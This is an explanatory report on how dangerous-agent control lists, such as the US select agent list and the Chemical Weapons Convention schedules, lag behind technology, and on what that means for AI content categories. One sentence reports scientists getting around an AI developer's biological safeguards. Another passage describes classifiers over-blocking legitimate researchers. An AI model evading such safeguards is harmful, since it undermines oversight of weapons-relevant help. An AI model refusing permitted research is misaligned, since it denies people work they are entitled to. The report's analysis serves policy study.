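# How lists of dangerous agents fall behind technology, and what that means for AI content categories

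## What are control lists and AI content categories, and how can each go out of date?

A control list is an official list of named agents, chemicals or items whose possession, transfer or use triggers legal duties. Governments use these lists to control dangerous pathogens, chemical weapons and the chemicals that go into illegal drugs. Companies that build AI systems have a related problem, because a system that answers biology questions can help a vaccine researcher and might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. They deal with it largely through content categories, which are written descriptions of the kinds of request or output that a system should block, limit or allow. Both tools require someone to describe the danger in advance. As technology changes, those descriptions may miss new dangers or keep restricting things that no longer warrant it.

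### What a control list does

An entry on a list is a piece of text that people have to match to things in the world. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, calls the text an "item" and the thing an "object". The European Union's export list, for example, covers infrared cameras through a long description rather than by name. It describes imaging cameras with a certain type of sensor that responds to a certain band of wavelengths, and the exporter and the licensing officer each have to judge whether a given camera fits. If it does, the holder must register, apply for a licence, declare stocks or admit inspectors, depending on the list. Much of the appeal of a list is that these duties apply without anyone having to prove that a particular camera or vial will cause harm.

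Many of the hard cases are dual-use, with both beneficial and harmful applications. Evans traces the idea back to the jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war and those useful in both. Restricting the last group burdens farmers, hospitals and manufacturers, so the wording of an entry matters. Broad wording, such as electronic equipment "specially designed for military use", goes out of date slowly but leaves a great deal to officials' judgement. Specific wording is easier for an exporter to apply, but Evans notes that officials must keep updating it as the technology changes. A sufficiently exact public description of a dangerous object also starts to resemble a blueprint.

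### Four official lists

The US select agent list names pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold, including the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention maintains the list for human diseases, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service maintains it for animal and plant diseases. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025), the list has 63 entries, and registered laboratories must undergo inspections, obtain an FBI risk assessment for each person with access, and promptly report any theft, loss or release.

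The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, has three graded lists of chemicals, called schedules. The member states decide what goes on them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) in *Updating the CWC*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons, Schedule 3 covers chemicals in wide commercial use, and Schedule 2 falls between them. Under Article VI of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, listed chemicals are subject to declarations and inspections, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1.

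The ban, however, covers more than the chemicals on the schedules. Article II counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty's annex, as reproduced by the Parliament of Canada, adds that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A toxic chemical that appears on no schedule is therefore still illegal as a weapon, but it is not subject to routine declaration and inspection.

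The Australia Group is an informal group of 42 states and the European Union that aligns its members' export controls. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation into the Iran–Iraq war revealed that western states had supplied chemicals and equipment for chemical weapons. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the group has five common lists, which cover chemical weapons precursors (chemicals from which controlled chemicals are made), chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Members change the lists by consensus and then apply them through national law. Exporting a listed item requires a licence, and the group's *Activities* page says this applies to 89 precursors.

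Drug precursors have their own UN tables, Table I and Table II of the 1988 convention against drug trafficking. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent members, assesses each candidate, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of UN member states, votes on it. Listing obliges governments to monitor international trade in the substance, seize it where there is evidence of illicit use, and require proper labels and records, according to the treaty text from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC, 1988). An importing country can ask for notice before any shipment of a Table I chemical. Governments now send 30,000 to 35,000 such notices a year for listed precursors, according to the INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025).

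### What an AI content category is

AI developers often group the gravest weapons topics under the heading CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the headings they use vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, whose four headings are CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's proposal to governments a month later also had four headings, but its weapons heading covered only biological weapons. Such headings name risks that a company means to manage. A content category is a more detailed instruction within a heading. It specifies, for example, which questions about a pathogen a system should answer for anyone and which it should refuse.

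A company applies the instruction in three places. The first is the written policy, which sets out what users may not do and what staff should count as a violation. The second is training, where developers show the model example requests with the responses they want, or reward it for those responses, until it tends to refuse some requests and answer others. After training, the category exists in the model only as that tendency, not as a set of written rules. The third is the classifier, a model that reads requests or outputs and labels those that fall in a category. The system can then stop the answer, cut it short or pass the exchange to a human reviewer.

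The written policy, the trained model and the classifier each contain a version of the same definition, and one can be up to date while another is not. An editor can change a sentence of the policy in an afternoon, but this doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Some classifiers take the policy text as input each time they run, so the new wording affects them quickly. Others learned from labelled examples and need new examples, followed by new tests.

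### Coverage gaps and over-blocking

A list or category can go out of date in two ways. It can leave out something dangerous (a coverage gap), or it can restrict harmless or useful work because it is too broad or too old (over-blocking).

Suppose a primary school has pupils with severe nut allergies and keeps a list of banned foods, which names peanut butter, almond biscuits and one brand of cereal bar. A year later, the local shop starts selling a cashew spread. Children can bring it in because it is not on the list, so the school has a coverage gap. The maker of the cereal bar has also removed the nuts from its recipe, but teachers still confiscate the bars, which is over-blocking. Adding the cashew spread to the list would close the coverage gap but would not stop the over-blocking.

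The head teacher might replace all the names with a description, "no food that contains nuts". That rule covers the spread and allows the cereal bar. But somebody now has to read the ingredients on every packet, and a hurried helper who looks only for the word "nut" will confiscate doughnuts. AI content categories tend to resemble this second rule, with a classifier doing the helper's job, and the classifier can misapply a category even when its description is good.

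Official lists have both faults. In a report on 2024, the INCB counted 147 chemicals in more than 500 incidents that governments had reported through its intelligence platform. Less than 15 per cent of those chemicals, or at most 22, were under international control. The count doesn't measure quantities, and some of the uncontrolled chemicals probably have legitimate uses that listing would disrupt. Still, it suggests that traffickers mostly used unlisted chemicals.

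Translation can cause over-blocking. Evans reports that the international export entry on unmanned aircraft also covered model aeroplanes when translated into Russian, and that the states concerned agreed to add a note exempting them. Over-blocking went further during the First World War. A 1909 declaration had sorted goods into lists of what a navy could seize, but it let each state move goods to a stricter list on its own authority, and by the end of the war practically all trade was contraband. Similarly, a state writing its own export list today may add to the agreed international list but may not remove anything from it.

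With AI systems, it can be hard to tell which of the two faults is present. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The company did not assert that they intended harm. The safeguards could have had a gap, or they could have been obstructing ordinary research, and the wording of a scientist's request may not be enough to tell which.

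### Where the delay comes from

Revision lag is the time between when a danger appears and when a control covers it. It arises because somebody has to notice the danger, somebody with authority has to decide to act, and the decision has to take effect. At the school, a parent must first spot the cashew spread. The governors, who meet once a term, must then agree to ban it. Finally, a new letter has to go home, and families have to read it.

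The 1988 drug convention sets out the same stages as formal steps. Governments report each year on unlisted substances they find in illicit manufacture, and any government, or the INCB, can notify the UN Secretary-General that a substance may belong in the tables. Governments then comment, the INCB assesses the substance, and the Commission votes, with a two-thirds majority needed to list it. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it, so the lag would be about half a year even if every earlier step took no time.

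The last stage also takes time in the European Union. The EU drugs agency (EUDA, 2026) assessed nine precursors in 2025. The resulting regulation came out in 2026 and applies from 18 September of that year, with a four-month transition for industry.

A delay of even a few months in listing a substance can matter. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) describes a shipment of three tons of a fentanyl precursor that authorities stopped in March 2025 through the system of advance notices. The substance had come under the convention only in December 2024. If it had been listed six months later, the duty to give notice on request would not yet have applied. Authorities might still have caught the shipment through a voluntary system for unlisted chemicals, which has existed since 2022, but only if the exporting country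 had chosen to use it.

Governments can know about a dangerous agent for decades before they agree to list it. Western governments knew of the Novichok nerve agents by the 1990s, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's members first agreed to schedule them in 2019. Better surveillance would not have shortened that delay. Critics of the Australia Group also attribute its slowness to decision-making, for reasons Brockmann lists: the group meets at most twice a year, needs consensus and lacks high-level political support. Brockmann partly defends the slowness, because the technical features that would define a list entry keep changing while a technology is taking shape, and a definition written too early may have to be redone.

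### Where the comparison is weak

Official lists mostly govern physical things and AI categories mostly govern information, but the two overlap. A customs officer can hold a drum of chemicals at the port, while nobody can take back a chatbot's answer once a user has copied it. Yet export lists also cover "technology", which they define as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and the Australia Group's controls extend to intangible transfers. Physical things can also be hard to track. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) contrasts pathogens with the fissile material in nuclear weapons. Pathogens occur in nature, are present in ordinary hospitals, and reproduce, so a count of vials is a poor measure of how much anyone has.

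Control lists and AI content categories also differ greatly in legal force. Breaking the select agent rules can lead to fines and criminal penalties. The Congressional Research Service finds that Congress has enacted no law with broad regulatory authority over the development and use of AI, and it describes industry standards and self-governance in place of one. A company can therefore change a category without winning a vote among dozens of states, which ought to shorten the deciding stage, though noticing the danger is no easier for a company than for a government. A company can also leave a category unchanged or loosen it, and in most cases no outside body has the power to object.

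Control lists and AI content categories also affect legitimate researchers differently. In 2024, 230 organisations held select agent registrations, which let their staff study listed agents once the government has checked who they are. A classifier usually has only the words of the request to go on. A broad control list can therefore still let the right people through, but a broad content category tends to turn away vaccine researchers along with everyone else, unless the company has some way of knowing who is asking.

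## How have lists of controlled pathogens been revised, and how long did it take?

The US government has kept a list of dangerous pathogens since 1997, and since 2002 the law has required a review at least every two years. The most recent review to change the list took almost five years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) part of the list, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) revises the Department of Agriculture (USDA) part. Some changes came within two years of the event that prompted them, but the SARS coronavirus went unlisted for nine years.

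### From transfers to possession

A former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, illegally bought the plague bacterium by mail order, and Congress responded in 1996 by telling HHS to regulate transfers of such agents. The first rules took effect on 15 April 1997, according to the official history in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. They applied only to laboratories that sent or received a listed agent, so a laboratory that already had the plague bacterium and never sent it to anyone did not have to register.

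In October 2001, someone posted four letters containing anthrax. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. In response, Congress first restricted who could have access to select agents. In June 2002 it passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which extended the controls to possession and use and required a review of the list every two years.

HHS then moved quickly compared with its later revisions. It published an interim rule on 13 December 2002, and the new regulations took effect on 7 February 2003, sixteen months after the anthrax letters. An interim rule can bind people before the agency has dealt with public comments, so problems tend to surface after it is law. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) describes one fix the department had to make, a second interim rule in November 2003 that let laboratories operate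 under provisional certificates while security checks on their staff were still under way. HHS issued the final rule in March 2005.

Complaints about the burden on research date back to the introduction of these rules. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported a forecast that the December 2002 rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. Only 230 organisations were registered in 2024. The figures don't show how many laboratories gave up work on listed agents and how many never had any.

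### Tier 1 and the late listing of SARS

In July 2010 President Obama ordered HHS and USDA to sort the select agents list into tiers and consider shortening it. A biennial review was starting anyway. HHS asked for comments that month, due by 20 August (*HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2010). The final rule came out on 5 October 2012, more than two years after the order.

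The revision shortened the list and created Tier 1, a subset of agents that present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastating damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold a Tier 1 agent must meet extra security standards and enrol staff in an occupational health programme. Until then, the regulations had no formal way to mark some agents as more dangerous than others. An agency could now reduce the burden on researchers by keeping an agent on the list but leaving it out of Tier 1.

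The 2012 rule also added the SARS coronavirus, along with the Chapare and Lujo viruses, which cause haemorrhagic fevers. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) gave laboratories until 4 December 2012 to report holding any of the three, and gave newcomers to the programme until 3 April 2013 to meet all its requirements.

The SARS outbreak ended in 2003. For the next nine years, a US laboratory could keep samples of the virus without registering them as a select agent, even though the virus had stopped spreading among people and laboratory freezers were among the likelier places to find it. SARS was already well known, so poor surveillance doesn't explain the delay. Part of the delay probably came from adding the virus through a general review, which also had to settle the tiers, the removals and the new security standards. But that accounts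 for only about the last two years, and the reviews required every two years had already come due several times before 2010.

### The coronavirus hybrids of 2021

CDC acted much faster on laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS coronavirus and SARS-CoV-2. It added them to the list as a single item on 17 November 2021, outside the general review, and published the final rule explaining the basis for the addition on 3 March 2023. Nobody could have made such a hybrid before scientists identified SARS-CoV-2, around the start of 2020, so the revision lag was at most two years.

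The entry is also unusual because it covers only viruses that result from deliberate manipulation. No hybrid had caused an outbreak, and CDC seems to have acted because laboratories had become able to make them. An agency can therefore list a danger before it has hurt anyone, provided it can describe the danger and is willing to impose requirements before issuing a final rule. When CDC asked for comments on the list in 2024, one person still objected to the hybrids' inclusion, but the agency cited its 2023 rule and kept the entry unchanged.

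### The review that ran from 2020 to 2025

CDC and APHIS opened the latest completed review on 17 March 2020, when each published a request for comments on agents it might remove. CDC received 335 comments. A committee of government experts reviewed them in seven meetings between 12 June and 11 December 2020.

The agencies published their proposals more than three years later, on 30 January 2024. Neither agency explained the gap in its final rule. The pandemic must have taken up much of CDC's attention, and the agencies used part of the time to draft a long set of new laboratory requirements, which they included in the same proposals. Comments closed on 1 April 2024, the final rules appeared on 17 December, and the changes took effect on 16 January 2025. The review took four years and ten months from the first notice to the effective date.

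The statute requires the agencies to review and republish the list every two years. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) notes that the agency began this review within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, the deadline applies only to the start of a review. By January 2016, nearly fourteen years after the act, APHIS had completed only its fourth review, according to an announcement carried by Bovine Veterinarian, *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*, whereas a two-year cycle would have produced about seven.

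The next cycle may also take more than two years. Two years from the last republication is 17 December 2026. On 8 September, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the White House's list of draft rules awaiting its approval, included no select agent rule from either agency.

### Why five agents came off

Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from infected cattle, bison, pigs or other animals, or from animal products. In its January 2024 proposal, CDC assessed them against the criteria in the 2002 act. Brucellosis usually resembles flu, kills about 1 to 2 per cent of people who go untreated, rarely passes from person to person and responds to antibiotics. The United States had developed one of the species as a weapon in the 1950s, but CDC noted that scientists had since identified many more potent pathogens.

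Those facts were already known in 2020, and most of the push for removal came from people who wanted to study the disease. Of the 335 comments CDC received that year, 325 favoured removing at least one *Brucella* species, and 286 of those concerned *Brucella abortus*, the species that infects cattle and bison. Livestock groups, state veterinarians and researchers argued that the select agent rules were holding back better diagnostic tests and vaccines for wildlife. One complaint was that existing tests gave false positives, which could threaten a ranch's business. Others said the restrictions discouraged young scientists from entering the field.

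APHIS had a specific legal reason to listen, because Congress amended the agricultural half of the law in 2018. APHIS must now consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research into the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. CDC's half of the law has no such test, although CDC may consider anything else it thinks appropriate. In its final rule, CDC justified the removals by citing the low death rate, the rarity of human transmission, the available treatments and strong public support.

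Most objections to delisting *Brucella* came from people concerned with clinical laboratories. One commenter told CDC that these laboratories reported brucellosis among their staff more often than any other infection, and predicted that hospitals would stop reporting exposures once the agent was off the list. CDC accepted that a small dose can infect, but replied that doctors readily recognise and treat the illness. This reply addresses the concern about severity better than the one about reporting. Health authorities still collect reports of brucellosis cases, but an exposure that makes nobody ill may now go unrecorded. Delisting does not affect an agent's biosafety level, so the recommended laboratory precautions did not change.

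The fourth removal was African horse sickness virus, which is often fatal to horses. One of the two commenters wanted it kept on the list because insects that can carry the virus live in the United States and the country has no vaccine of its own. APHIS agreed that the disease is deadly but held that the legal test was narrower and concerned whether anyone is likely to use the pathogen for bioterrorism and what would follow if they did. The agency removed the virus because it spreads only through insects and vaccines exist abroad.

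APHIS received only one comment about the fifth agent, the maize pathogen *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, and that comment was in favour of removal. The pathogen still stayed on the list for as long as the three *Brucella* species did, because all five agents were part of the same review.

### Changes that the agencies rejected, dropped or postponed

The 2020 notices had also raised the possibility of removing several other agents, including the bacteria that cause typhus and Q fever and a vaccine strain of anthrax. CDC received 27 comments on these and a few related agents. Opinions were mixed, and CDC kept all of the agents on the list. It also considered adding four hantaviruses but decided against it.

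Regulators did not always do what most commenters wanted. CDC's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 although nine of the ten people who commented on the idea opposed it. Eight of them thought CDC had not shown why Nipah should rank above other pathogens that need the highest level of containment. CDC replied that the virus passes between people, kills an estimated 40 to 100 per cent of those it infects and leaves some survivors with lasting neurological damage. APHIS, which shares responsibility for Nipah, had forgotten to propose the same change, so it added the change to its own final rule.

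CDC proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 while leaving the toxin there, and nine of fourteen comments supported this. In the final rule, the agency still agreed that the bacteria do not meet the Tier 1 standard. It kept them in the tier anyway because laboratories would have struggled to apply one set of rules to the organism and another to its toxin, sometimes within a single experiment. CDC knowingly accepted some over-blocking, and its reason seems fair, since an exact list can be harder to follow than one that is slightly too broad.

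The agencies postponed the second half of their proposals, which included new definitions of loss, theft and release, checks on high-containment laboratories, treatment of those laboratories' liquid waste, and a duty to report finding a select agent that nobody knew was there. Commenters had raised legal and practical objections to many of these proposals. CDC separated them from the list changes to avoid delaying the list, and promised another rule later.

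That rule had not been issued by September 2026. USDA's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda, Spring 2025* (2025) had already listed the biennial review as a completed action. One of the postponed items returned on 8 September 2026, when CDC opened a comment period on a new form for reporting discoveries. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary, the reporting requirement was still only a proposal, and comments would close on 9 November. The summary also reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Some were samples that a departed scientist had left behind, and others had labels with obsolete names, so it was unclear whether the rules applied to them.

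### Why a name still needs rulings

Biologists keep renaming the organisms on the list and dividing them into separate groups, and obsolete labels are one result. In the 2024 rule, CDC replaced "Ebola virus" with the genus *Ebolavirus* to match the current classification, and noted that the regulations cover any virus classified in that genus. It also added a footnote directing readers to a website for up-to-date virus names, so the programme can adopt new names without a rulemaking for each one.

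Renaming an entry can change what a list covers, as CDC found with monkeypox virus. The virus has two main variants, called clades, and CDC had excluded the milder one from the select agent rules in 2012. In 2024 it proposed to rename the entry "Mpox virus (clade I)", so that the text would name the regulated variant. But during the 2022 outbreak, laboratories had used tests that detected the virus without identifying the clade, and CDC had told them to treat such samples as a select agent. Under the new name, it would have been unclear whether the rules covered those samples, so CDC kept the old one.

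Even when the name on a list is settled, officials may have to decide case by case which strains it covers. Junín virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever in Argentina, is a select agent. A weakened strain used as a vaccine has been exempt since February 2003, but the exemption lapses if somebody alters the strain in a way that restores or increases its virulence. On 26 December 2024, nine days after the revised list came out, CDC gave notice that certain altered versions had become more virulent and were therefore subject to the rules. The notice appears in the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024), a collection of bulletins to laboratories.

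The list did not have to change for this. The entry for Junín virus and the exemption for the vaccine strain stayed the same, and the general condition already covered any alteration that made the strain more dangerous. But a laboratory could not tell from the condition alone whether it covered the laboratory's own version. Someone had to produce evidence about the particular alteration, and CDC had to confirm it. Earlier in 2024 the programme had issued a similar ruling on whether its regulations apply to messenger RNA from the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

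Officials can also loosen the rules case by case. In 2024 the head of APHIS used an existing power to exempt H5 avian influenza viruses from the agency's select agent requirements for three years, so that more laboratories could work on the disease. The viruses stayed on the list, and import and transport permits still applied. This eased the burden on researchers faster than the *Brucella* removals did. But the exemption is temporary, so a laboratory that builds a research programme on it can't be sure the exemption will continue.

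Some commenters in 2024 wanted CDC to go further. One argued that a list can no longer deal with engineered and unknown agents and that the programme should regulate by risk. Another wanted oversight of the genetic material from which someone could build a select agent, an idea related to earlier proposals to define agents by their sequence. CDC conceded that new technology is making it easier to create dangerous agents synthetically, and promised to study the risk. It could add more tiers at the next review, but only Congress could replace the list, because the 2002 act requires CDC to maintain one.

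### The Australia Group's pathogen lists

No statute sets a schedule for the Australia Group to review its two lists of pathogens for export control, and every change needs the agreement of all its members. Changes to the select agent rules need the consent of only two departments of one government, but removing a maize disease still took almost five years, even though nobody had asked to keep it.

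The two kinds of list can also differ. A US laboratory no longer has to register to keep a species that CDC has removed from the select agent list, but it still needs a licence to export that species if the Australia Group lists it.

### How long each change took

The table gives the lag for the main changes to the select agent list. Each row depends on which event starts the clock.

| Starting event | Change to the controls | Lag |
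|---|---|---|
| Congress orders rules on transfers, 1996 | Transfer rules in force, 15 April 1997 | About 1 year |
| Anthrax letters, October 2001 | Possession rules in force, 7 February 2003 | 16 months |
| End of the SARS outbreak, 2003 | SARS coronavirus listed, 5 October 2012 | About 9 years |
| Scientists identify SARS-CoV-2, around the start of 2020 | Coronavirus hybrids listed, 17 November 2021 | At most 2 years |
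| Review of five agents opens, 17 March 2020 | All five delisted, 16 January 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| CDC creates Tier 1, 5 October 2012 | Nipah virus joins Tier 1, 16 January 2025 | 12 years 3 months |

The figure for the five removals almost certainly understates how long the list was out of date. It counts from when the agencies first asked for public comment, but antibiotics for brucellosis are much older than that. For additions, an outbreak or an attack at least provides a date to count from, but over-blocking usually has no such event. It harms a small group of specialists, who must wait for the next call for comments.

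The Nipah row has the longest lag, and new evidence doesn't explain it. The two studies CDC cited on the disease's severity date from 2007 and 2008, before Tier 1 existed. The delay probably did little harm, because every laboratory registered to hold Nipah virus in 2024 also held another Tier 1 agent and so already had the extra protections.

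## Why did the chemical weapons schedules go 22 years without a change?

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 with three schedules of chemicals, and its members first agreed to change them on 27 November 2019. They added nerve agents known as Novichoks, which Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s, and two families of carbamates, a separate class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War. There seem to have been no further changes as of late 2026. Only a member state can propose a change, and none proposed adding Novichoks until after a Novichok poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The process that follows a proposal doesn't explain the wait, because a proposal that nobody opposes can take effect in about a year.

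### What the schedules cover

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what members must consider before adding a chemical to a schedule. For Schedule 1, they consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, whether it poses a high risk for another reason, such as a close resemblance to a listed agent, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. A chemical that armies once used as a weapon can still go on Schedule 3 if industry makes it in bulk. Members only have to take these criteria into account, so they can disagree about whether a chemical qualifies, as they did in 2019.

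Within each schedule, part A lists toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors. Some entries name a single substance. Others describe a whole family, which can include substances that nobody has made yet, so the schedules cover far more chemicals than they have entries. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024), a notice from India's national authority for the treaty, counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. During the 22 years without an amendment, new chemicals could therefore still come under control if they belonged to a listed family. The Novichoks did not belong to any family in Schedule 1.

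A state with a facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must give the OPCW its location and a description, declare each year's planned activities in advance and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make very small quantities for research or medicine are exempt.

### Why the unlisted agents were already illegal

The general purpose criterion, which bans any toxic chemical meant for a prohibited purpose, made Novichok weapons illegal from the day the treaty took effect. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Chlorine appears on no schedule, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but a state that fills a bomb with it has made a chemical weapon. The quantity must also fit the purpose. A defence laboratory can justify a tiny amount of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not several tonnes.

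Listing the Novichoks therefore left the ban unchanged but added declarations and inspections. These matter because the criterion depends on intent, which is hard for outsiders to establish. Nobody routinely inspects work on an unlisted chemical, so the evidence tends to come from a defector or a poisoning. A state that hides a weapons programme may also lie in its declarations. But if inspectors find an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical, they can show a breach without proving what the stock was for.

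Members can also clarify the criterion without changing the schedules. The Trench's *OPCW*, a disarmament blog's account of the members' 2021 conference, describes a decision about chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The decision recorded an understanding that spraying people with these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. South Korea's delegate said the decision created no obligations for members, so it is probably easier to dispute than a schedule entry.

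Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, argues in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that lists are an inherently limited way to apply a general ban. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the convention's general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference.

### How members change a schedule

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides two routes for changes. An amendment to the main text needs a special conference at which no state votes against it, followed by ratification by every state that voted in favour. Changes to the schedules follow a simpler route:

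1. A member state sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to all the other members.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal's consequences.
3. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days from receipt of the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it.
4. Members have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it becomes final.
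5. If any member objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on a different period.

The first two time limits overlap, so an unopposed proposal should take no more than about 360 days. A single objection can delay a proposal but cannot defeat it, because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

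### From the Salisbury attack to the amendment

The attack of 4 March 2018 targeted Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and poisoned his daughter and two police officers. In late June, two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

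No state filed a proposal until seven months after the incident. As Kelle recounts, Guatemala asked on 4 April whether the incident might lead to a change in the schedules. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change, although Article XV leaves proposals to member states. The Director-General asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board for advice in May, and the board suggested in July that members consider additions. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted a joint proposal in October.

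The joint proposal covered two large families of Novichoks, one of which included the agent reportedly used in Salisbury. On 30 November, Russia submitted a rival package of five elements: two narrower versions of these families, a single additional Novichok, the carbamates, and a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

The Council approved the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the Council voted to reject the Russian package. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reported that the OPCW's staff had found that four of the package's five elements met the guidelines for Schedule 1 and that the fifth might not. Russia refused to withdraw the fifth. Its embassy blamed the rejection on "politicized causes", while Canada's ambassador accused Russia of trying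 to distract attention from the use of Novichok.

On 9 April, a few days before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference. Russia offered to merge them, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. Russia dropped the fifth element in September, and in November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus at the same time.

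The four new entries in Schedule 1 took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have become final in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around October, so the dispute caused a delay of nearly eight months. It also made the list longer, because the carbamates and the extra Novichok came only from the Russian package. No recent attack had prompted anyone to list carbamates. The United States had researched them but never turned them into weapons, which Costanzi and Koblentz think is probably why the original schedules left them out. They seem to have been added in 2019 mainly because Russia wanted a proposal of its own.

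The delay may also have let one site escape declaration. Members do not have to declare facilities they dismantled before the new entries took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the Novichok work began. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules.

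### Why nobody proposed it earlier

Costanzi and Koblentz report that the original schedules omitted the agents because Western governments kept them out of the treaty negotiations, fearing that discussion would expose their intelligence sources. The governments also worried about publicising a new class of nerve agents, since an exact entry might interest someone who wanted to make one.

Both arguments weakened in the late 2000s, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, published a memoir that described the agents. Governments could no longer keep the descriptions from the public by staying silent, though they could still leave readers unsure whether the descriptions were accurate. According to Kelle, published accounts contradicted one another. The Scientific Advisory Board looked into the agents in 2011 and found nothing to confirm any of the accounts. When the Director-General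 asked again in 2018, the open literature still held no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them or how to treat victims.

The lack of evidence hindered the board, which relied on published science, more than it hindered governments with their own intelligence. Any of those governments could have shared what it knew or filed a proposal, but that would have confirmed which published descriptions to take seriously. Until the Salisbury attack, governments apparently judged that this would do more harm than inspections would do good. The general purpose criterion probably made waiting easier, since using the agents was illegal anyway.

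The burden on industry explains much less of the delay. The advisory board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, and a chemical with substantial peaceful uses would be a poor fit for Schedule 1. The US Department of Commerce did ask companies in August 2019 how the proposed additions would affect them, and this routine request made public the contents of the Russian proposal, which the OPCW had kept confidential. Industry may have more to lose from additions to Schedules 2 and 3, which cover chemicals that companies sell, but the Novichok case offers no evidence on that.

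The need for consensus is harder to assess. A two-thirds majority could have overruled Russia, and the Council showed in February 2019 that it was willing to vote. Still, members prefer consensus, and the sponsors of a proposal before 2018 would have been asking Russia to help list agents that it denied ever having made. They might have expected a long dispute over chemicals that nobody was then known to be using against people. Russia's choice of carbamates after Salisbury suggests that it wanted to show that other countries had studied nerve agents too, and this gave the two sides something to trade.

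Secrecy seems to have been the most important of these reasons until the late 2000s. Over the next decade, the main obstacle was probably that no well-informed government wanted to be the one to propose the change.

### What the new entries still left out

In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. According to Kelle, the OPCW reported that the agent combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of such a gap in April 2020 and urged members to widen the new entries to cover complete families, so that nobody could avoid the schedules by making a close relative of a listed agent.

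Legal coverage was also only part of the work, because inspectors identify a chemical by comparing a sample with reference data. The Executive Council approved adding data on the new chemicals to the OPCW's database in March 2021, nine months after the entries took effect, and again in March 2022. By the end of 2023, the handbook of declared chemicals included 84 from the new entries, so laboratories in some states evidently work with them, perhaps to develop detectors and treatments.

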